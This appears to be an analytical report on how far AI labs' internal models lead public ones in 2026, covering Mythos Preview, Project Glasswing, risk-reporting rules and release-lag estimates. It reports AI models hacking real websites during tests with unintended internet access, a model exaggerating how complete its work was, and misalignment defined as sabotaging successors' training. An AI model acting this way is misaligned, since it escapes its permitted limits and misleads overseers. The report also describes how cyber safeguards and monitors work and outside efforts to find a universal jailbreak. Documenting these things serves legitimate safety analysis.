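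Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's version for security work, was just as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting bugs. Epoch AI attributed similar claims about the ordinary GPT-5.5 partly to people testing an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger, but several older benchmarks were too easy to show the difference.

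It is much less clear how far Mythos Preview improved on older models at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations that had used the model, and the number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and anyone who searches that much more will find more flaws, perhaps even with an older model.

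The strongest evidence for scepticism comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. However, this was a particularly hard test because those tools had already found the easier flaws.

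Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test comes closest to a fair comparison, since it gives models open-source code with no clues about where the flaws are. Mythos Preview made the software crash in 76.7% of cases, a real but modest improvement over Opus 4.8's 61.5%. Epoch AI concluded that the practical advantage probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious, both of which save people time.

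### The same model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one set of weights and differ only in their safeguards, as do the 5.2 versions that followed. On most tasks, the release of Fable 5 gave the public a model at least as capable as Mythos Preview, which the Glasswing partners had been using since April. Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 77.8% for Mythos Preview. In cybersecurity and biology, however, safeguards restricted the public's access to capabilities that Fable 5 had.

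Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A small program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and flags anything suspicious. A separate language model then examines the flagged requests and helps determine whether to block them. When a request is blocked, Opus 4.8 takes over in the chat applications, but developers who use the model directly get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic reported that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions.

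The gap between Mythos 5 and the public model, Fable 5, was small for ordinary programming. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, 0.3 points more than Fable 5. On a newer version of Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with Fable 5's safeguards switching to Opus 4.8 in about a fifth of attempts. The gap was large for writing exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the steps in ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 completed 40%. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same test, so public users could expect roughly Opus 4.8's performance.

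This arrangement also explains how Anthropic went from having no adequate safeguards to a general release in 18 days. It made the classifiers broad so that it could launch sooner, and accepted that they would block harmless work. For example, most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quoted Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

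An access gap lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. But AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule out such methods, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

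### What Project Glasswing did for defenders

Glasswing was meant to give the people who maintain important software a head start before attackers got a similar model. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These companies got the model for free, so they are not neutral judges of it, but Mozilla's fixes are more concrete evidence than praise would be.

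Fixing open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those rated serious and confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. This partly answers the complaint in April that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75.

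The delay came from a shortage of people. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix already exists, write to the maintainers and wait for them to repair it. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses repairing their own code moved faster, even with a weaker model. They used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

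In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier called the programme a fantastic PR move. He objected that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust it on the details. Anthropic answered that it could not describe flaws that attackers might still use. That is a good reason for temporary secrecy, but it weakens as the months pass.

About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of reported flaws. The total number of findings had risen to 26,153. The ledger listed 2,736 of them, of which 202 were fixed and 245 withdrawn, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

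Garrity put the share of findings fixed at 0.8%, which is a little harsh because maintainers had not yet heard about most of them. Of the roughly 2,300 open-source flaws in the ledger that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn, maintainers had fixed about 9%, or 18% if the dashboard is right. Either way, most were still open after five months. The ledger appears to leave out repairs that partners made to their own products, which is probably where Glasswing helped most.

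### Did access stay limited?

Anthropic widened access in steps. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, which brought the total to about 200. In June existing users could switch to Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned a programme through which other security organisations could apply, but Penn told Axios there was no clear timeline.

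As with GPT-2, competitors were not far behind. GPT-5.5 went on sale within weeks of the Glasswing announcement and did not cause a disaster. By 20 May, some people in the security industry thought the early fears were exaggerated, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). But a quiet first month is weak evidence that they were, because most attackers had no access to Mythos Preview itself.

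By late June the debate had shifted to models that anyone can download. Uren (2026) discussed a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Uren took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from people who would misuse them.

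By 1 September, OpenAI's Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview. This is the best evidence of how long Anthropic's lead lasted. The two companies may have run the test differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that OpenAI had caught up in exploitation within five months of the Glasswing announcement. OpenAI also restricted Astra, so at least two companies had hacking abilities that the public still could not freely use.

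## What have developers disclosed about their internal models?

Anthropic published a lot about Claude Mythos Preview because it was announcing the model. A developer has much less reason to describe a model it never intends to sell, and most of what the public knows about such models comes from a rule Anthropic set for itself. In August 2026, Anthropic published test scores under that rule for "Model 2", an internal model slightly ahead of its best released model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also review some of their internal models but publish less about them.

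### Anthropic's reporting rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the company's models together, as they stood on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication, whereas a system card accompanies the release of a particular model.

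The report must cover every model that the public can use. It must cover an internal model only if staff were using it on the coverage date and Anthropic has decided that its risks could significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier Risk Report. Only two kinds of risk count for this purpose:

- High-stakes misalignment, where a model that the company relies on heavily sabotages its work, for instance by manipulating how its successors are trained or the evidence about their safety.
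- Automated research, where AI replaces or dramatically speeds up top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically in scope.

Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than every model it has already analysed in public. This comparison includes models that Anthropic has described only in a system card. The policy sets no deadline for making the decision, and the 30 days do not start when staff begin using the model.

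In April 2026, Anthropic published a risk analysis of Mythos Preview, a model its staff had been using since late February.

### Which internal models need never appear?

The rule for internal models depends on risk, so a model can be well ahead of the public ones without triggering it. Applied to some typical cases, it works out like this:

| Internal model | Must Anthropic report on it? |
|---|---|
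| Does large-scale, fully autonomous research | Yes |
| Much riskier than every model already analysed | Yes, within 30 days of Anthropic's decision |
| Slightly riskier than the models in earlier Risk Reports | No |
| Far better at mathematics or biology, but no riskier in the two areas that count | No |
| More capable, but better behaved or more closely controlled, so that the risk is no higher | No |
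| Finished, but not yet in use by staff | No |

Under Anthropic's policy, a large advance in a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons is enough to require a new analysis when the model is released to the public, but not when it stays internal, presumably because few outsiders could misuse a model that only staff can reach. The policy also has no separate trigger for hacking, so an internal model that was far ahead in hacking would need a report only if Anthropic thought the skill made sabotage or automated research much more dangerous.

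Small increases in risk can still add up to a required report, because the policy compares each new model with the models Anthropic has already analysed, not with its immediate predecessor. If Anthropic trains three internal models in a row, each slightly riskier than the last, and reports on none of them, the third may differ enough to require a report. A long period without a report is therefore some evidence about the gap between internal and public models. If Anthropic is following its policy, it suggests that the company has not judged any internal model to be significantly riskier than those it has described. But the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", and Anthropic makes the judgment itself.

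Whether a model appears in a Risk Report can also depend on when staff start using it. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 by 15 July 2026, the coverage date of the August report. Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February, before it announced any Mythos model, so Model 2 was probably far enough beyond the models in that report to qualify for inclusion. If staff had started using Model 2 on 16 July, Anthropic could have left it out of the August report. In the next report, due by February 2027, Anthropic could have compared Model 2 with Mythos 5, which the August report covered. Model 2 was only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, so Anthropic might never have had to mention it.

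Anthropic can also remove material from the public version to meet legal obligations or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It must disclose that it has done so, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Before July, the policy promised it to all staff with regular clearance.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions for themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and he thinks it should next time. METR's outside review of the February report (2026) concluded that the report did not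 adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

### The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also applies to some models that customers never see, including agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are significant and substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI promises to publish test results for major deployments, but the framework sets no timetable for public reports on internal models. The company was revising the framework in August 2026.

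OpenAI sometimes discloses more than this. In August, it warned about Astra almost four weeks before the first customers got the model. But OpenAI was preparing Astra for release, and the warning concerned one dangerous ability. The public knows far less about the unnamed model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. The September 2025 version extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. For each review, staff prepare a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable. The company assesses this argument itself and does not have to publish it. Outsiders learn about its unreleased systems mostly from research announcements, such as the one for the AI co-mathematician. Meta's TestGen-LLM also became public through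 a description of the engineering work.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their precautions mainly on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, while Anthropic's duty to report depends on how a model compares with earlier ones. Anthropic's comparison is more useful for tracking the capability gap because it can reveal progress between thresholds, but it also gives the company more discretion.

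### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic had published the report by 14 August, near the end of the 30 days allowed after the coverage date. The report discloses two internal models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely even inside the company. Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and noticeably better for internal work, though Anthropic said the step was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

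Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have kept the model private because it was specialised for internal tasks, seemed too dangerous, or might help competitors move faster.

Model 2 also shows how quickly a company's description of its best model can go out of date. In the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained. That may have been accurate at the time, but five weeks later its staff were using a slightly better model.

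The report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz describes a failure that Anthropic did not notice, and so could not disclose, until it did a retrospective review after the events at OpenAI. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents a model hacked real websites.

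The report gives two scores that allow a comparison between Model 2 and Anthropic's other models:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI (general capability) | – | 161.29 | 162.79 |
| CoBench (diagnosing problems in Anthropic's systems) | 54.8% | 50.3% | 62.8% |

Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by 1.5 points on the AECI, which looks negligible, but by 12.5 percentage points on CoBench, where it fails a quarter fewer tasks.

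### What the tests measure

To calculate the AECI, Anthropic fits a statistical formula to the models' results on many benchmarks. A simplified version of the method treats each benchmark as having a difficulty, d, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model with ability θ should then get a score of about

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results, so Anthropic can compare models that have not taken exactly the same tests. In the September version of the index, Anthropic used 97 results for Mythos 5 but only 46 for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic fixes the scale by setting the score of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024, at 130.

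CoBench is much narrower. It tests whether a model can find the root cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. Anthropic gives the model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from before the engineers solved the problem. Another model then grades the answer against the cause the engineers found.

Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff completely would score at least 85% on CoBench, and perhaps much more. Model 2's score is a little over a third of the way from Mythos 5's score to 85%. Reaching 85% would not prove that a model could do the whole job, though, because CoBench is closer to a test of experienced troubleshooting and does not measure whether a model can choose a good research question or design an experiment.

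### How much time is 1.5 points?

Dividing the lead by a rate of progress turns it into time. The answer depends on the rate:

| Rate of progress | Points per month | Time to gain 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz's estimate | about 1.5 | about a month |
| Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models (8 points in four months) | 2 | about three weeks |
| Anthropic's trend before Mythos Preview (13.6 points a year) | about 1.1 | about six weeks |

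Epoch AI's figure is the least suitable of these because it doesn't measure one company's progress. It also uses the public ECI, while Model 2's score is on the AECI, which Anthropic calculates from its own benchmark results. Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, so a point on one scale may represent more progress than a point on the other. The three-week estimate is therefore only a rough check on the others.

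Anthropic's own trend avoids both problems. It leaves out the jump to Mythos Preview, after which progress looked faster. That omission now seems reasonable, because by September Anthropic believed that the jump was a one-time rise in the trend line and that progress had since continued at about the old pace.

Model 2's 1.5-point lead is less certain than any of these rates. Anthropic's 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 in September ran from 156.30 to 165.46, about six times as wide as that lead. The comparison between two models is probably somewhat more reliable than that, since an unusual set of benchmarks would tend to push both scores in the same direction. Still, the result is compatible with no lead or with one of several months.

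Anthropic also recalculates every score when it adds new models and tests. Mythos 5 fell from 161.29 in August to 159.46 in September, although the model had not changed. This drop of 1.83 points is larger than the gap between Mythos 5 and Model 2. Comparing Model 2's August score with another model's September score would therefore be a mistake. It is safer to measure how far each model was ahead of Mythos 5 in the same version of the index:

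| Model | Lead over Mythos 5 | Version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 1.50 | August |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.27 | September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.52 | September |

Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the coverage date, had almost the same lead as Model 2. On 1 September, Anthropic made Fable 5.1, a version of Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards, generally available. So the public probably had a model at least as capable as Model 2 on this index less than seven weeks after the coverage date. That fits the estimate of about a month, although comparing leads from two versions of the index adds some error.

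Released models took an estimated seven weeks to catch up with Model 2, which has no release lag of its own.

### Why CoBench shows a larger gap

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. A point on the index is not a percentage point, and a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in scores on a test of the right difficulty. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.2 in the formula above, if the weaker model scores 50%, a model with 1.5 points more ability scores 57%. If the benchmark is so easy that the weaker model scores 95.3%, the stronger one scores 96.4%. The same difference in ability then produces a gap of about one percentage point instead of seven, and a few badly written questions could obscure it.

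Benchmarks that have become this easy for the best models are called saturated. If many of the benchmarks in an index are saturated, the index's estimate for the best models depends on the few that are still hard.

Anthropic built CoBench to avoid this problem. According to Mowshowitz, it left out tasks that Mythos Preview already solved reliably, so the remaining ones are hard enough to separate the best models. The scores therefore don't measure the share of all such problems that a model can solve. Both models would do better on everyday troubleshooting at Anthropic, which includes the easier problems, and the gap between them would probably be smaller.

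Model 2 may also be better at this kind of work than at most other things. Mowshowitz suspects that the AECI underestimates Model 2, because Anthropic had little reason to give an internal model broad skills. A company can also train an internal model on its private code and documents, as Google did with "Gemini for Google". That would help on CoBench but make little difference to a general index. If Anthropic did this with Model 2, part of the 12.5-point lead would come from familiarity with Anthropic's systems, which would be of little use outside the company.

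Mythos 5 scored lower on CoBench than Mythos Preview, although it was newer and did better on many other tests. Mythos 5.1 later scored slightly below Opus 5, even though Anthropic's staff had the impression that it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic says this may be because Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations, in which case the score partly reflects how long a model keeps looking.

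Because of this, the size of Model 2's lead depends heavily on which model it is compared with. Against Mythos Preview, the lead is 8 percentage points instead of 12.5. Neither lead can be converted into months, because CoBench scores have not risen steadily from one model to the next.

Anthropic said only that the step to Model 2 was smaller than the step to Mythos Preview, which was worth several ordinary releases. Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's choice of comparison that Model 2 was probably several releases ahead for internal purposes, but almost any improvement would be smaller than the step to Mythos Preview. The scores fit a smaller lead, of about a month in general ability and more in diagnosing problems in Anthropic's own systems.

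### What remains when the tests are too easy

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated tests of its models' ability to do AI research, but its recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. The company did not run these tests for Mythos 5.1. It gave most weight to its staff's experience of working with the model when deciding how close the model was to replacing researchers.

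Staff experience with a model is evidence about things that benchmarks miss. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts even when the guesses were easy to check, exaggerated how complete its work was, and kept repeating actions that were not working. Outsiders cannot check a company's impressions of its own model, however. Anthropic also measures how much AI is speeding up its research, but it removed many of those measurements from the public version of the August report.

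Outside testers can fill part of this gap if they see a model before its release. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. Anthropic gave METR results from 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and arranged an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research. METR also used one source of information that it could not disclose.

METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was likely more capable than the public models of the time. The model did especially well on a small version of a competition to train a language model quickly, where it could measure its progress at every step. It was still below expert level on two tests that depend more on judgment, one of which involves carrying out open-ended research and writing a report.

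An independent comparison like METR's would show how far ahead an internal model is, but Anthropic published METR's findings in the system card that accompanied the release. The public could therefore read that Mythos 5.1 was probably better than any model available at the time of the comparison only once the same model was on sale as Fable 5.1.

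## How can outsiders estimate the gap?

METR could compare Mythos 5.1 with public models because Anthropic gave it access before release. Most outsiders have to rely on public information, such as release dates, announced results, anonymous models on ranking sites, leaks, and signs of how companies use their chips. Charnock and colleagues warn that the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess, which also makes it hard to judge how much harm a thief could do with one. The methods below can all be wrong by months, for different reasons.

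### Release lags from published dates

The simplest method is to find a date on which a model already existed and count the time until its general release. Release dates are easy to find, and Epoch AI lists them for most well-known models. The starting date is much harder to find, because companies seldom give one, and those that do don't all mean the same thing by it.

For GPT-4, Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, count about seven months from the end of pretraining. They also count ten months of secrecy for o1, the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, because a project called Q* existed by November 2023. Here are those two lags with some others:

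| Model | Event that starts the clock | General release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months |
| GPT-4 | Start of OpenAI's safety work before release | 14 March 2023 | 6 months |
| o1-preview | Q* known to exist, November 2023 | 12 September 2024 | 10 months |
| o3 | OpenAI's first publication about it, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | nearly 4 months |
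| Claude Fable 5 | Staff start using Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 3½ months |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's public warning, 7 August 2026 | 4 September 2026 | 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | End of training, July 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | over 3 months so far |

Averaging the last column would be a mistake. The lags for o3 and Astra are minimums because they are counted from an announcement. The ten months for o1 is probably an overestimate, because Q* was a research project and nothing public shows that OpenAI had a model as good as o1 when the project first became known. The Fable 5 row starts with one model and ends with another.

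The date when the lag ends can be ambiguous too. Customers lost access to Fable 5 three days after its launch and got it back on 1 July, according to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of how old the models in published evidence are. The lag is 105 days if it ends at the launch and 127 if it ends on 1 July. In late June, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, still described Mythos as withheld for "4 months and counting" in its post *Beware delaying public deployment*.

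### What counts as "trained"?

Suppose a company finishes pretraining a model on 1 January, gives staff a usable version on 1 March, finishes post-training on 1 May and releases the model on 1 June. Staff had a useful lead of three months. An outsider will estimate five months after hearing that the company "trained" the model in January, or one month after hearing that training ended in May.

Real statements are just as ambiguous. Amodei said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before January 2025, which implies a lag of roughly two to five months if he meant the June 2024 version, and six to nine if he meant the October one. He also didn't specify whether this training included post-training.

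The leak about Claude Mythos in March 2026 had the same problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes a draft announcement in which Anthropic said it had "finished training" the model. Anthropic then confirmed to reporters that it was training and testing a new model. Both statements could be true, since post-training can continue after pretraining ends, and Anthropic did keep changing the model's training after staff began using it in February. The same article reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud. A reader who counted both models as "trained" would be comparing two different stages.

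### First crossing: the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

Outsiders can avoid some of this trouble by dating an ability instead of a model. They can measure the time from when an internal model first achieves a certain result to when any model in general release achieves the same one. This works even if the company never sells the internal model or sells it under a different name.

OpenAI's result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, is a good test of the method. An experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level in July 2025, so the gap is measured from that month. In August, AI Frontiers reported that the public would have to wait months for the model.

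The end of the gap is harder to date. By 7 April 2026, GPT-5.4 had scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO, the American mathematics olympiad, according to results collected in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. Anyone could pay to use GPT-5.4. If its score counts as a match, public models caught up in a little under nine months.

Nine months is probably too long, though, because the USAMO takes place only once a year, in spring. A public model might have been good enough by autumn 2025, but the next USAMO wasn't until spring 2026. Testing later models on the July 2025 problems would avoid the wait, but the solutions have been online since the contest and may be in the models' training data. The two olympiads also set different problems.

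The lower limit is even less certain. If "months" meant at least two, counting from August, OpenAI held its model back for about three months after the contest, but a competitor could have released an equally good one sooner. The evidence therefore allows a lag of roughly three to nine months, though the upper end looks less likely. This estimate covers only olympiad mathematics. People who used only Anthropic's public models still had no comparable model in April, because Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse than GPT-5.4 on the USAMO.

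The choice of test matters as much in hacking. *How good is Mythos?*, a post on the blog Point Estimate, argued that GPT-5.5 tied with Claude Mythos Preview on every cybersecurity evaluation, including the broader challenges set by the UK's AISI. GPT-5.5 went on sale in April 2026, so if the two did tie, the public got an equally capable model about two months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. On a Microsoft benchmark, according to the post, Mythos Preview's score was almost exactly on the existing trend.

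Mythos Preview led on AISI's simulated networks and on some tests of writing exploits, so "every evaluation" is too strong. Epoch AI believed that some of the ties came from testing an early version. If so, two months is a fair estimate for the version staff received in February, but too short for the one partners received in April.

Companies also choose which results to announce. A laboratory that tries its experimental models on ten difficult contests is likely to publicise the one where a model won. That result shows the company's lead where it is greatest, and outsiders may mistake it for a lead in everything. Some of these wins are partly luck, and a second attempt might fail.

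A lab can announce a result long after its model first had the ability, which makes the lag measured from the announcement too short. Averaging only the completed lags also leaves out results that no public model has matched yet, and some of those may turn out to have the longest lags.

### Anonymous trials on ranking sites

Sometimes the public can use an unreleased model without being told what it is. The ranking site Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and asks them to vote for the better one. LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, confirmed that it had worked with several developers to bring new models to the site.

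In late April 2024, a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on LMSYS's Chatbot Arena and impressed users with its answers to difficult math problems. Landymore's *Mystery Deepens as Super Powerful AI Appears, Then Disappears* describes what followed. Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who writes about AI, put the model at about the level of GPT-4, and later thought it might be better. Sam Altman posted about having "a soft spot for gpt2". Simon Willison thought the model could be a secret OpenAI preview. Within days, LMSYS took it down, citing unexpectedly high traffic.

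OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, about two weeks after gpt2-chatbot disappeared, which suggests that gpt2-chatbot was an early version of it. Epoch AI's capability index puts GPT-4o at 128.3 and GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released that April, at 127.3. On that assumption, gpt2-chatbot would have been about one point ahead of what OpenAI was already selling, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

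A developer has little reason to enter a model in such a trial until it is nearly ready, so the sightings cover only the last part of the release lag. Models meant for internal use never appear. The votes also reflect which answers people like, and a visitor who asks for a poem or a short proof learns little about whether the model can work on its own for a day. Still, outsiders can ask the model their own questions in an anonymous trial, which they cannot do with a leak.

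### Leaks and what staff say

The Mythos leak happened because a setting in Anthropic's website software made nearly 3,000 internal documents public. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for over a month by then, and the company announced it less than two weeks later, so outsiders learned of the model only slightly earlier than they would have without the leak. The leak was also poor evidence of the size of the lead. Draft announcements among the documents described the model as "currently far ahead" of every other model in cybersecurity, but Anthropic had an interest in making it sound impressive.

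Employees know more about unreleased models than any leaked announcement reveals. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Some wanted the companies to stop releasing frontier models, and others thought they should stop training new ones.

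With so many sources, it is hard to doubt that both companies had better models in November 2026 than the ones they were selling. The description "far more powerful" is harder to use to estimate the gap, because it comes without a test, a date or a public model for comparison. The people who speak to a reporter about a model's dangers are also likely to be the ones most alarmed by it.

Buck and Anders, by contrast, estimated in spring 2026 that a job at a frontier company was worth about as much to a well-connected safety researcher as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The employees they asked gave a similar median answer. Buck and Anders doubted that staff learned about capabilities in particular much sooner than outsiders, because companies were releasing models soon after finishing and testing them.

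That estimate covers information about safety research, training methods and how companies make decisions, as well as capability. Employees may not know what other teams in their company are doing, and they depend on rumours for news of competitors, as outsiders do. Even people with access to a model can misjudge it, as when ChatGPT's reception surprised the people who built it.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Mills was writing about half a year later, after more training runs. A model two or three months ahead can also look far more powerful if those months included a breakthrough. But neither group of employees was a random sample. Buck and Anders would like someone to do a proper survey of company staff, which would be more useful if its questions were about a named test instead of a general impression.

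### Computing power and known training runs

A large training run needs a lot of chips and electricity, which are difficult to hide. Outsiders can estimate its size by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each, the share of that speed the run really achieves, and the running time:

training computation = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that, the training run takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. An outsider who knows when the data centre opened can estimate the earliest date such a model could exist.

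The estimate shows what a company could have trained, but the company might have used the chips during those 90 days to serve customers or run thousands of small experiments. If it used only half of them to train the model, the estimate should be half as large. The company could also have abandoned the run.

Changes in how a company uses its chips are sometimes more informative. In March 2026 OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, after a report that it was costing about $1 million a day. R&D World reports that OpenAI wanted the chips for coding, for business customers and for the unreleased Spud. That was good evidence that Spud existed and that OpenAI cared about it, but it didn't show how capable the model was.

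Computing power is also becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. According to The Indian Express, METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic found that the company's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. An outsider who had counted only Anthropic's chips would have expected slower progress. Better methods and longer post-training are much harder for outsiders to detect than a new data centre.

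The gap also depends on how much computing power a model uses after training. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* points out that two tests of the "same" model can differ in reasoning effort, tools, memory and the number of copies working together. A company's staff can run a public model with far more computing power than a customer would pay for, and comparing release dates won't show that advantage.

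### Models that never come out

The average release lag is biased because it counts only models that have been released. If a company finishes five models in January and releases one each in February, March and April, the average lag at the end of April is two months. If the other two come out after 8 and 12 months, the average for all five is 5.2 months. If the company never releases them, an average for all five can't be calculated.

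The median works better. Three of the five models were out within three months, so the median lag is three months regardless of when, or whether, the other two are released. But outsiders can calculate it only if they know there were five models, and they usually learn of the withheld ones late or never. For example, METR disclosed the existence of a 2022 model four years later.

Anthropic's recent models show how much outsiders can miss. According to METR, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October 2026, and all three were still unreleased in early November. METR also understood that Anthropic used other codenames internally. If Anthropic later releases one of them as a numbered Claude model, outsiders may not recognise it and could count it twice, once as withheld and once as released.

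Leaving out internal models also distorts estimates of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors), notes that results from the public models alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old rate. That change is small next to METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but it shows that people using public data were underestimating how fast Anthropic was moving.

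Unreleased models can also be worse than public ones. In April 2022 Google published results for PaLM, a large language model that Epoch AI lists as unreleased. PaLM scores 114.6 on Epoch AI's index, four points below GPT-3.5, which outside developers could already use. Both scores are very uncertain, but they don't suggest that PaLM was ahead. Google published PaLM's results as research, whereas companies today usually announce an unreleased model because it has done something remarkable.

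### Working out a past gap

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it and compare its scores with those of the models the public had while it was unreleased. They can then estimate the gap in points as well as months. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-3.5 scores 118.6, so OpenAI was probably about 7 points ahead of the public in late 2022.

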